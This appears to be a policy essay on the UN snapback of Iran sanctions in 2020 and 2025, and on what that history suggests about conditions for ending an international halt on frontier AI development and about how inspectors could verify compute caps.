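President Trump could end American sanctions relief on his own in 2018, but he could not restore the UN sanctions. Resolution 2231 had a separate procedure for those, known as snapback. Any government in the deal could start a 30-day countdown to the return of the old sanctions, and Russia and China could not stop it with a veto. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020 and failed. The E3 used it in 2025, and governments still disagree about whether they succeeded.

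### Thirty days to keep the relief

The UN Security Council set out the procedure in paragraphs 10 to 13 of the resolution:

1. A "JCPOA participant State" notifies the Council of an issue that it believes to be significant non-performance of commitments under the deal.
2. Council members have ten days to submit a draft resolution that would keep the old sanctions lifted. If nobody does, the Council's president must submit one.
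3. The Council votes on the draft within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the Council adopts the draft, relief continues. If it does not, six of the old resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

The government that complained can stop the countdown by telling the Council that the issue has been resolved.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China can block new sanctions on Iran. Under snapback, the Council votes instead on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. If the United States, Britain or France vetoes that resolution, the sanctions return. Western governments were giving up sanctions that had taken years to negotiate, and they did not want to depend on Russia and China to restore them.

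Germany could also start the countdown, although it has no veto. To block the draft resolution, it would have needed a permanent member to veto it or at least seven members not to vote for it. The EU could not start the countdown because it is not a state.

A government in the deal could begin restoring the UN sanctions by stating that it believed another party's non-performance was "significant", a term that neither the deal nor the resolution defines. This required no finding by inspectors, whereas the IAEA had to make forty findings before the sanctions ended. Before leaving the deal, Trump could have complained under its dispute procedure, waited a few weeks, notified the Security Council and vetoed the draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, despite the IAEA's good reports.

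The drafters had some reason to leave the inspectors out of snapback. If it had required an IAEA finding, Iran could have tried to prevent one by refusing access. But as a result, Iran's relief depended on inspectors only at the start.

Snapback was also hard to use for small breaches, because it restored all six resolutions at once and Iran had warned that it might then stop meeting its commitments. Companies got little protection, because the Council promised to exempt contracts they had already signed from the restored sanctions only if those contracts were also consistent with the old resolutions.

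### The dispute procedure in the deal

Paragraph 36 of the deal sets out a complaints procedure. A government that believes Iran is breaking the deal can complain to the Joint Commission, which has 15 days to resolve the matter. Iran can also bring complaints. Any participant can then refer the matter to the foreign ministers, who have another 15 days. Either side can also ask for a three-person Advisory Board, with one member chosen by each side and one independent member, which has 15 days to give a non-binding opinion. The Joint Commission then has up to 5 days to consider that opinion.

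Those stages would take 50 days if they ran one after another. But the ministers and the board can work at the same time, so Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) gives a limit of 35 days, though the participants can agree to extend the first two stages. If the complaining government is still dissatisfied at the end, it can stop performing its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both.

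The deal and the resolution treat the dispute procedure differently. Under paragraph 37 of the deal, the notification should describe the government's good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure. In paragraph 10 of the resolution, the Council only "encourages" the participants to use it, and paragraph 11 does not make it a condition of notifying. The negotiators noted in a footnote to the deal that the resolution's provisions were not part of the deal. A government that skipped the procedure could therefore argue that its notification was valid, and its opponents could dispute that.

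### August 2020: a participant that had left

The UN's restrictions on selling heavy weapons to Iran were due to end in October 2020. In August the United States proposed extending them, and only the Dominican Republic voted with it. On 20 August Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Security Council that Iran was in "significant non-performance" of its commitments under the deal.

Trump had left the deal two years earlier, in a memorandum on "Ceasing U.S. Participation in the JCPOA". But paragraph 10 of the resolution names eight "JCPOA participants", including the United States, and the Council had never changed the list. The United States argued that this list was a definition, and that it therefore remained a participant for the purposes of the resolution, which was binding and separate from the deal.

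This argument has some merit, because the Council could have written that a government lost its rights on leaving the deal, but did not. Still, paragraph 10 encourages participants to settle their differences through the deal's procedures, which begin in the Joint Commission, where the United States no longer had a seat. "Participant" also ordinarily means someone who takes part. Even John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser when the United States withdrew, wrote that it had no standing to use snapback.

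Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected, most of them arguing that a country outside the deal could not invoke it. Their objections did not depend on Iran's conduct, which by then was well outside the deal's limits.

Indonesia's ambassador, Dian Triansyah Djani, the Council's president for August, said on 25 August that the members did not agree and that he was "not in the position to take further action". He submitted no draft resolution, and neither did Niger's ambassador, who took over in September. The United States held that this made no difference, because the old sanctions would return if the Council adopted nothing within 30 days. Pompeo announced on 19 September that they were back.

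UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that he could not act while it was uncertain whether the process had started. The UN did not revive its sanctions committee, and almost every government continued as before. The Biden administration withdrew the notification in February 2021.

The Council made no decision in 2020 on whether the United States had standing, although the Iranian Mission to the UN has since claimed that it "confirmed" the United States did not. Council members gave their opinions, two presidents declined to act, and the Secretary-General waited for a decision that never came. Restoration was supposed to be automatic, but someone still had to accept that a valid notification had arrived, and the resolution did not specify who.

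### August 2025: the European notification

The E3 had lodged a complaint under paragraph 36 in January 2020 and later suspended it. By the summer of 2025 they had little time left to use snapback, which would lapse with Resolution 2231 on 18 October. They also wanted to finish the process before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October, according to Security Council Report.

In July they offered to extend the resolution for a limited time if Iran let IAEA inspectors back into its nuclear sites, accounted for its highly enriched uranium, and resumed negotiations with the United States. Iran did not take up the offer.

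On 28 August, the three countries' UN envoys sent the Council their foreign ministers' notification (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général*). Each government gave notice "individually", which matched the resolution's reference to a participant state. The ministers did not need an IAEA finding, but they based most of their case on the agency's reports. Iran had about 8,413 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 409 kilograms enriched up to 60%.

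This time the Council's presidency treated the notification as valid. On 8 September South Korea, president for that month, submitted the draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted but delayed the vote while talks continued. The next day Iran and the IAEA signed their agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. According to Security Council Report, the agreement did not satisfy the E3, apparently because it set Iran no deadlines and nobody could verify Iran's compliance before the 30 days ended.

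The Council voted on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported the draft, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft was five votes short of passing, so the reversed veto did not affect the result.

Russia and China then proposed extending the deal and the resolution by six months, to 18 April 2026. They had dropped an earlier clause that would have kept the Council from acting on Iran during the extension and so prevented the E3 from using snapback, but they still asked for no specific steps from Iran. According to the UN's account of the 26 September debate, Sierra Leone wanted "concrete and timebound steps" to restore access and lower enrichment, and Slovenia wanted precise conditions. Every member voted as it had a week earlier, so the result was again 4 to 9 with 2 abstentions.

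The countdown ended at midnight GMT between 27 and 28 September, which was the evening of the 27th in New York. The restored resolutions required Iran to suspend all enrichment, including the low-level enrichment the deal had allowed. They also brought back restrictions on arms, missile technology, finance and shipping. The UN Secretariat notified all member states and put the old sanctions lists back online, which it had not done in 2020. The EU restored its own nuclear sanctions the next day.

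In both cases the majority of the Council got the result it wanted. The drafters had designed snapback so that one government could restore sanctions against the wishes of everyone else. When the United States tried this in 2020, the presidency and the Secretariat did not cooperate. The E3 might have met the same resistance if most members had opposed them. But the American claim to be a participant was much weaker than theirs, so we cannot tell from these two cases how much majority support mattered.

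### Was the European notification valid?

Russia argues that the E3 had to go through the dispute procedure in paragraph 36 of the nuclear deal before triggering snapback, and that they skipped it. Its foreign ministry made this argument in a statement that Polyanskiy (2025) forwarded to the Security Council in *Letter dated 29 August 2025*. The ministry also denied that the Joint Commission had ever met to consider the E3's complaint of January 2020.

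The E3 have the better evidence on the meetings. The EU's foreign policy chief, who coordinated the commission, acknowledged the complaint on the day the E3 made it. The participants agreed to allow more time, and the commission met on 26 February 2020 to follow up. The chair recorded "serious concerns" about Iran's implementation. The commission met again in September and twice in December, once with the foreign ministers. Russia could reply that these meetings also covered other business and that the E3 had suspended their complaint. The Advisory Board never met, but paragraph 36 makes it optional, and Iran could also have asked for one.

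The E3 may not have needed to complete the procedure. At the first vote, according to the UN, Britain's ambassador argued that the resolution required only a participant's notification. On the wording of paragraph 11 alone, she was right. *UN Sanctions on Iran*, a legal analysis by Sedehi, sets out the opposing view that paragraph 11 has to be read together with the deal because the Council attached the deal to the resolution. Even on that reading, paragraph 37 of the deal calls for a description of good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure. The E3 included one in their notification, and the meetings of 2020 and the long negotiations that followed probably count as such efforts.

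Each side has accused the other of failing to exhaust the dispute procedure in paragraph 36 of the deal. Sedehi points out that the E3 had earlier rejected Iran's reasons for exceeding the deal's limits on this ground. In a letter of 8 August 2025, the E3 (2025) wrote that Iran had activated the procedure only in July 2020, but the Iranian Mission to the UN dates Iran's complaint to 10 May 2018, two days after the American withdrawal.

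Iran's second objection is that the E3 acted in bad faith. Foreign Minister Araghchi told the Council on 26 September that Iran had reached an agreement with the IAEA and that the E3 had gone ahead anyway. He also said that he had settled terms with his French counterpart two days earlier, but that American pressure had undone them. France's ambassador said instead that Iran had refused specific steps on inspections and would not disclose where its highly enriched uranium was. The Cairo agreement with the IAEA was not public, so it is harder to judge how much Iran had conceded.

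Iran has a fair complaint about the demand that it negotiate with the United States, which had left the deal and had bombed Iranian nuclear sites three months earlier. Nothing in the deal required such talks. But the E3 had no duty to offer an extension, and their terms were easier than a return to the deal's limits. Under paragraph 13, only the government that gave notice could stop the countdown by reporting that the issue was resolved. This gave the E3 a great deal of power over Iran, which the Council had agreed to in 2015.

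The objection about the E3's own conduct damages their reputation more than their legal case. They claimed to have honoured their commitments continuously, but in October 2023 they kept sanctions that they had promised to lift. In *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025) argued on behalf of China, Iran and Russia that governments that had stopped performing the deal could not invoke it. The three countries had earlier quoted the International Court of Justice, which held in a case about Namibia that a party that disowns or does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them.

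Paragraph 11 contains no such condition. Sedehi adds that the court has repeatedly refused to treat a claimant's own misconduct as grounds for dismissing its claim at an early stage, though it has left open whether such misconduct could affect the final judgment. The E3 had also stayed in the deal, unlike the United States, and Iran had negotiated with them as participants in 2021 and 2022.

Iran defends its breaches as a response to restored American sanctions, and paragraph 26 of the deal seems to allow such a response. But the E3 can make the same argument, since they kept their sanctions in 2023 in response to Iran's enrichment. If any breach took away a government's right to complain, hardly any party could have enforced the deal by 2025.

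The last objection is that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, so nothing remains to enforce. Paragraph 8 set that date, but under paragraph 9 the resolution would not expire if snapback had already restored the old sanctions. The E3's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) makes the same point through paragraph 12, under which a completed snapback cancels paragraph 8. This objection therefore works only if the snapback notification was invalid for some other reason.

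The E3 have the stronger case on the text, mainly because the Council made the trigger easy to meet. An IAEA finding would not have changed the argument much, because the figures in the notification already came from the agency's reports and most of the dispute was about who could complain, by what procedure, and whether Iran had an excuse.

### Two readings at the same time

Governments now act on opposite views of whether snapback restored the UN sanctions. In a letter of 24 October 2025, China, Iran and Russia told the IAEA's Director General that he no longer had a mandate to report under Resolution 2231. They sent the Security Council a copy with their *Letter dated 30 October 2025* (2025). In June 2026, France, Britain, the United States, Bahrain, Denmark, Greece, Latvia and the United Arab Emirates called on every UN member to apply the restored sanctions in full, according to Arab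 News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). If a Chinese company sells missile parts to Iran, Britain considers the sale a breach of international law, while China holds that no UN sanctions forbid it.

The UN can do little about such a sale. Its sanctions committee on Iran includes all fifteen Council members and works by consensus. The chair proposes a decision, which takes effect if no member objects within ten days. Russia or China can therefore block additions to the sanctions list and even the agenda for a meeting. In September 2026, the day after the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Council, both countries opposed a push to get the committee working again (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

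Snapback had also revived a panel of experts to investigate violations, but the panel never operated. Guterres proposed members, but the Council never approved them because appointments also need consensus, as Nichols (2026) explains in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September 2026. The United States drafted a resolution to extend it for a year, but Russia and China vetoed it on 17 September. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

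Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that the extension had no legal basis because snapback had been illegal. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, replied that the experts would have exposed forbidden cooperation between Iran and its partners, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Russia and China's legal objection may have been sincere, but they also had an interest in avoiding close scrutiny of their trade with Iran.

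The drafters had protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but the veto still applied to the committee and the panel that were supposed to make the sanctions effective. According to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026), Britain's ambassador told the General Assembly that the sanctions still bound every member state, but conceded that losing the panel would make the Council's work harder.

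By 1 October, the United States was trying to get around the Council by pushing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). After Russia ended the UN's expert panel on North Korea in 2024, the United States and ten other countries set up their own monitoring team. A similar team for Iran could gather and publish evidence, and Russia and China could not veto its reports. But Russia and China could easily dismiss the reports as the work of Iran's opponents, and the team could not add names to the UN's sanctions list.

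The restored sanctions still have some effect because they give willing governments a legal basis for seizing cargoes and freezing assets. But the old UN resolutions never banned Iranian oil exports, and most companies that might have obeyed the UN had already left Iran because of American sanctions.

### What a clearer clause would have settled

The drafters could have prevented much of this dispute with a few more sentences:

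- **Who may complain.** The resolution could have stated that a government loses the right to use snapback on the day it leaves the deal. That would have settled the 2020 case. It could also have stated whether a government's own breaches affect this right.
- **What must happen first.** The Council could have required the dispute procedure and asked the Joint Commission's coordinator to confirm in writing that it was finished, with a deadline for going to the Council afterwards. Or it could have stated that a notification was enough by itself.
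- **Who accepts the notification.** The Council could have told the Secretary-General to accept or reject it within a few days, on formal grounds only. A presidency that changes hands every month is a poor place for this decision, as the E3's hurry to finish before October suggests.
- **What comes back.** The Secretary-General could have had the power to appoint the expert panel, with a mandate that lasted as long as the sanctions. The committee could have taken routine decisions by majority.

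It is harder to say whether the drafters should also have required an inspectors' finding. That requirement would have protected a compliant Iran from a hostile government, which was a real danger in 2018. The drafters could also have counted an unjustified refusal of access as a breach. The E3 could easily have met either test in 2025, so they would have lost little. Anyone drafting a reversal clause for an AI agreement would face the same choice.

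Clearer wording would have made Russia and China's legal position harder to defend and given hesitant governments less reason to wait, though it would not have made the two countries enforce sanctions they opposed. The negotiators may have left some of these points open because they could not agree on them. In 2015 they were worried mainly about Iran breaking the deal, and a rule for what would happen if one of the other governments left would have been awkward to propose.

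## Conditions proposed for ending an AI halt

People who propose an AI halt usually describe the restrictions at length but say little about how they would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses the ending most fully and observes that it "has received little attention", though some people see the lack of an agreed exit as a barrier to any agreement. The United States and China would both want to know what would let their companies start again before stopping them.

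The conditions proposed so far are of four kinds, and the sanctions on Iran and Libya supply an example of each:

- A date: the restriction ends when time runs out, as the UN's limits on Iran's missiles did in October 2023.
- A measurable fact: an inspector can count or observe it, such as whether Natanz had more than 5,060 centrifuges in place.
- An expert judgement: specialists weigh the evidence and may reasonably disagree, as with the IAEA's Broader Conclusion.
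- A political decision: governments choose and may take anything into account, as France did when it held up the Security Council's vote on Libya in 2003.

### Waiting for a consensus

The best-known condition comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025. The one-sentence letter, quoted in full in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed the letter, including five Nobel laureates, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

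These are minimum conditions, so a government could accept that both had been met and still keep the ban, whereas the UN sanctions on Iran had to end once the IAEA's report arrived. The letter also leaves open who would declare a consensus. According to Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. A later poll might show that opinion had changed, but polling couldn't determine how much support counts as "strong" or whether the Chinese public has to agree too. A treaty would have to settle these questions, though a one-sentence letter can't be expected to.

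A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, along with research that leads towards superintelligence. They expect that the halt might need to last for decades, and they suggest that the conditions for lifting it could include:

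- a field of alignment research with a "years-long track record" of solving its problems, alignment being the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend;
- an "established consensus" that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI;
- a globally monitored AI project that "proceeds with due caution".

World leaders might add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues say the details are open to debate. Their explanation of the treaty includes the list, but the draft's articles on duration and amendment do not mention it.

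Most of these conditions require expert judgement. Inspectors could confirm that a global AI project exists, but someone would still have to judge whether it was being run cautiously.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published another plan, called Plan A, in *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* recommends the plan through a story in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of it, summarises the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as able as the most brilliant people. Those systems spend the following years working on alignment in heavily guarded data centres. Development resumes "once we're very certain that AIs are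 fully aligned", which might be around 2040.

The year 2040 is therefore a guess about when the experts will be satisfied. If they are not, the pause can continue indefinitely, as Rodriguez and Cox point out in their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader. Alexander also writes "we" without specifying who has to be certain. He hopes that researchers will eventually build a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it is aligned, so that less depends on opinion, but he describes this as the best case.

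In Alexander's account, the aligned systems would then advise on when to build stronger ones. If they advised that making superintelligence safe would take until 2100, he would give them until then. Because people would be relying on this advice, a mistake in judging the first systems to be aligned could lead to a mistake about when to build the stronger ones.

### Who would have to agree

Scher and colleagues describe in more detail who would decide. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern their proposed treaty by consensus. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body with its own Director-General would oversee training and track chips, somewhat as the IAEA tracks uranium. The technical body could also test new models to see whether the limits still made sense, and propose raising or lowering them.

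Either government could veto a proposal to raise the limits. The Director-General could change a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. This power is presumably meant for tightening the rules. Other countries could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but only the Council's members would decide.

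The treaty has no end date, so the halt would continue for as long as either the United States or China wanted it to. This resembles the 1991 resolution on Iraq, under which the ban on Iraqi exports lasted until the Security Council agreed to end it. Scher and colleagues consider this a strength because it makes the limits harder to relax under short-term pressure. But a government that had fallen behind in AI could use its veto to hold back the other country, however far alignment research had progressed.

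A country could leave the agreement after twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and cooperate with the other countries' efforts to "certify" that it could no longer train dangerous systems.

The draft uses certification for one other purpose. A country that attacks another's data centres to stop forbidden development must end the attack upon "Coalition certification that the relevant activities have ceased". This resembles the Iran model because a formal finding ends a coercive measure, but the coalition consists of the treaty's own members, and the attacker can also stop on its own judgement. The articles on duration and amendment provide no such certificate for ending the halt itself.

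Under Plan A, as Alexander describes it, American auditors inspect Chinese data centres and Chinese auditors inspect American ones. Other countries take part as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" in exchange for a share of the benefits. The same two governments would then gather the evidence and decide how to respond to it.

Dario Amodei proposes American legislation, which would neither start nor end an international halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower gains in capability "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". The legislation outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Outsiders would test the models, and the government could block risky training. The wait would end on a set date, while a block would presumably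 last until officials were satisfied. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed a similar division of work for releasing models, in which independent evaluators would assess them and the government could block deployment.

Anthropic has set itself a smaller restriction, delaying the main training of its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The date is a minimum, which leaves room for a later judgement about whether the company is ready.

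### Raising a limit or ending an agreement

Finke assumes a treaty between China and the NATO countries that caps the computing power used to train an AI system. Meeting a *relaxation condition* would raise the cap, and meeting a *termination condition* would end the treaty. Governments could, for example, raise the cap from 10²⁴ operations to 10²⁵ after one condition is met and to 10²⁶ after another. Finke treats termination as a form of relaxation because a high enough cap would have the same effect as no cap.

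Ending a halt in steps of this kind is better than a single restart, because governments can stop if the first increase goes badly and each step requires less confidence than removing every limit at once.

A fixed cap on computing also becomes less restrictive over time, even if governments never agree to relax it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year, as researchers find better methods. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 (3⁵) in five years, and a developer could build a much stronger system under the same cap. This is one reason they want to restrict research as well.

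Finke also looked for precedents in well-known treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the ozone layer and climate change. None of them contains criteria for ending the whole treaty once its purpose has been achieved. Some have fixed terms, such as the fifteen years of the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, but the treaties mainly set out how a single country may leave. Several allow this after "extraordinary events", a phrase that has led to disputes. North Korea, for example, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still do not recognise it.

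Finke's survey does not include the JCPOA, which has a feature the other agreements lack. Seven Security Council resolutions ended once inspectors reported that Iran had taken a list of agreed steps. The deal is an imperfect model for ending an AI halt, however, because the inspectors' report led to the end of sanctions, which other states were using to put pressure on Iran. A cap on AI training has more in common with the limits on Iran's enrichment, and most of those were to expire on set dates.

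Other writers on AI agreements have mentioned the Iran deal for different reasons. Scher and colleagues cite it in a history of sanctions and military strikes against dangerous programmes. Baker (2023) lists it in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* among the agreements that were not formal treaties. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, mentions it when discussing "breakout time", the time a country would need to build a weapon once it decided to. Alexander says the deal "barely made it two years" and concludes that an AI pause should not drag on. Two years is about right for American participation, which lasted nearly 28 months after Implementation Day, but Iran kept to the main limits for another year.

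### Finke's four criteria

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. *Accuracy* is whether meeting the condition means the risk has been dealt with, even if companies try to satisfy only its wording and opponents of AI try to keep it unmet. *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met and trust the evidence. *Preservation of sovereignty* is whether a government keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind. *Precedent* is whether something similar has worked before.

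Finke grades seven types of condition as follows:

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
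| Sufficient progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness gets a high grade for accuracy. Finke uses "preparedness" to mean both safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and job losses. One option is a council of experts that estimates the risk of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Governments might refuse to be bound by its estimate, since some would worry more about unemployment and others about losing control of AI.

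They could instead give the experts narrower questions. Finke suggests a list of technical problems, like the prize problems in mathematics, that researchers would have to solve before the halt ends. Another possible condition is a capable model that produces nothing harmful while well-paid testers attack it for a set time. A third is a model whose outputs researchers can fully explain using concepts they have found inside it. Each country might also have to submit a plan for dealing with advanced AI. Finke recommends none of these in particular and considers none sufficient alone.

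A group that wanted the halt to continue could make the incident test fail by causing an incident on purpose. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. People would keep using existing AI systems during a halt, and a long period without serious harm would be mildly reassuring, but it would be weak evidence about stronger systems. A country whose participation in the global project is required could also block the restart by staying out.

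Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking rests on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect it to bring great wealth. Such governments would care most about restarting neither too early nor too late.

The Iran negotiators, by contrast, put verifiability first because neither side trusted the other's judgement. The United States and China don't trust each other much either, and in Finke's scenario neither can shut down the other's chips. If they disagreed about whether an accurate but vague condition had been met, one might restart while the other called it a violation. Verifiability should therefore rank higher, but governments shouldn't choose a condition only because it is easy to check.

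### Five years to write the conditions

Because nobody can yet specify an adequate level of preparedness, Finke would have governments start the halt first and write the conditions for relaxing it later. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries agreed to study the damage to the ozone layer. Two years later they added binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. AI develops too fast for such a gap, so Finke would impose the limits at once and postpone only the terms for loosening them. The plan would work like this:

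1. The parties cap training and set up a new organisation.
2. Over the next five years, the organisation proposes relaxation conditions. They must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
3. If the parties accept the conditions, the organisation determines when they have been met.
4. If the parties cannot agree on conditions within five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

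A party could also leave because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is roughly four months, so the other parties would have some time to respond if a country outside the treaty started building one. Finke would omit this clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

The new organisation would have a bigger job than the IAEA had in Iran, where governments wrote the list of conditions and inspectors checked it. It would both draft the conditions and later decide whether they had been met. Because the parties could reject the draft, the organisation could not impose conditions that most of them thought too lax or too strict.

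The fourth step is the plan's weak point. An extension needs agreement, so a government that wanted to restart could reject every draft and wait for the five years to run out. Companies that expected this could stock up on chips and prepare their training runs. Finke acknowledges this danger with any fixed time limit. Finke also suggests a variation in which only some of the parties have to approve the conditions, but this would help only if the reluctant government was not one of them.

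A deadlock would keep the halt in place under Scher and colleagues' treaty but end it under Finke's. If restarting too early could cause an irreversible disaster, Scher and colleagues' rule is safer. But governments may agree to a halt only if it ends unless they renew it, just as Iran accepted limits on enrichment because they had end dates.

### Sorting the conditions

The table sorts the main conditions by what they mostly depend on and shows who would decide.

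| Condition | Proposal | Kind | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years pass without agreed terms or an extension | Finke | Date | The calendar |
| Perhaps 60 to 90 days pass before the next step | Amodei | Date | The calendar |
| A global AI project exists | Scher and colleagues | Measurable fact | Not specified |
| The project proceeds with due caution | Scher and colleagues | Expert judgement | Not specified |
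| Scientists broadly agree that it is safe | Statement on Superintelligence | Expert judgement | Not specified |
| People are very certain that AI is aligned | Plan A | Expert judgement | Not specified |
| The public strongly supports it | Statement on Superintelligence | Political decision | Not specified |
| Both governments agree to raise the limit | Scher and colleagues; Plan A | Political decision | United States and China |
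| Officials lift a block on training | Amodei | Political decision | US government |
| Preparedness reaches an agreed level | Finke | Depends on the terms | New organisation |

Finke comes closest to naming who would certify that a halt can end. Scher and colleagues' technical body could do the testing, but the two governments would still make the decision. Amodei's outside testers would likewise inform a government.

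Few of the conditions in the table are measurable facts, and even those require a political choice about how much proof is enough. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many inspections a year a ban on all nuclear tests would need. According to War on the Rocks, neither side's number came from a technical expert. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

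The proposals also differ from the Iran deal in what a country gets for complying. Iran received sanctions relief after finishing a list of steps. In Scher and colleagues' draft, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, so a government gets access to them by joining and accepting supervision. A closer parallel would be for the United States to promise to ease its controls on chip exports to China in stages, each after an inspector confirmed that China had taken a listed step. China would gain something before the halt ended, and the United States could withhold the next stage if the inspector reported a problem.

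## Which of those conditions an inspector could confirm

Under a cap on AI training, inspectors could count chips. But most of the proposed conditions for ending a halt concern what AI systems can do and whether people can control them, and no instrument measures either.

### Counting chips

Training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which cost about $30,000 each in 2025. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, nobody could keep more than 16 of them outside a monitored building. The draft measures chips against the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, so that one limit can cover different types. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, spying and tips from insiders. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

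An inspector can count only the chips that someone has declared or found, just as the IAEA's January 2016 findings on enrichment covered only declared facilities. IFP warns that technical checks work only if each side is confident that the other has no large unreported data centres. It wants American intelligence agencies to search for them with satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales.

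### Working out what the chips did

An inspector can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 chips would reach a cap of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, while 16 would need about five years. Because the difference is so large, an inspector can often rely on rough figures.

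Scher and colleagues would also require approval for any run above 10²² operations. The margin is much smaller at this lower limit, because sixteen chips could pass it in under three weeks, in a building that inspectors have no reason to visit.

The calculation also gives only the most that the chips could have done. During a halt, data centres would keep running existing models for their users, and inspectors would have to tell this work apart from training. IFP describes four ways to do so without exposing a company's secrets, each with an obvious weakness:

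- Meters in the data centre record signals such as power draw, which suggest what kind of work the chips are doing. An operator might disguise training to look like ordinary use.
- Secure features inside the chips vouch for how the owner uses them. Nvidia already offers an early version, but the owner has the chips in hand and can try to tamper with them.
- Spot checks rerun a small sample of the work to see whether the results match what the operator declared. They cannot sample work that the operator left out of its records.
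- An AI inspector reads confidential material, answers a narrow question, such as whether the company broke the agreement, and then loses its memory of what it read. Both governments would have to trust the AI.

None of these methods is mature, and most have no working prototype. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on them. IFP proposes a consortium of government, industry and charitable funders to build test equipment and a pilot data centre. It also suggests a competition in which teams sign mock agreements, run real AI work, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. The competition seems a good way to find weaknesses before a government does.

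Until such tools exist, IFP expects a reliable international agreement to require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. Scher and colleagues would likewise start with inspectors who have constant physical access to the chips. Inspectors could therefore confirm a crude limit today, since it is easy to see whether a data centre is running. A limit that allowed only some work would do less damage to the economy but would be much harder to check.

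### Research that needs few chips

Better methods weaken a cap on computing power, so some proposals would also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions or support them. Checking is difficult mainly because much of this research takes little equipment. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developing around half of them took fewer than eight H100s or their equivalent. That is less than half the number the draft treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored building.

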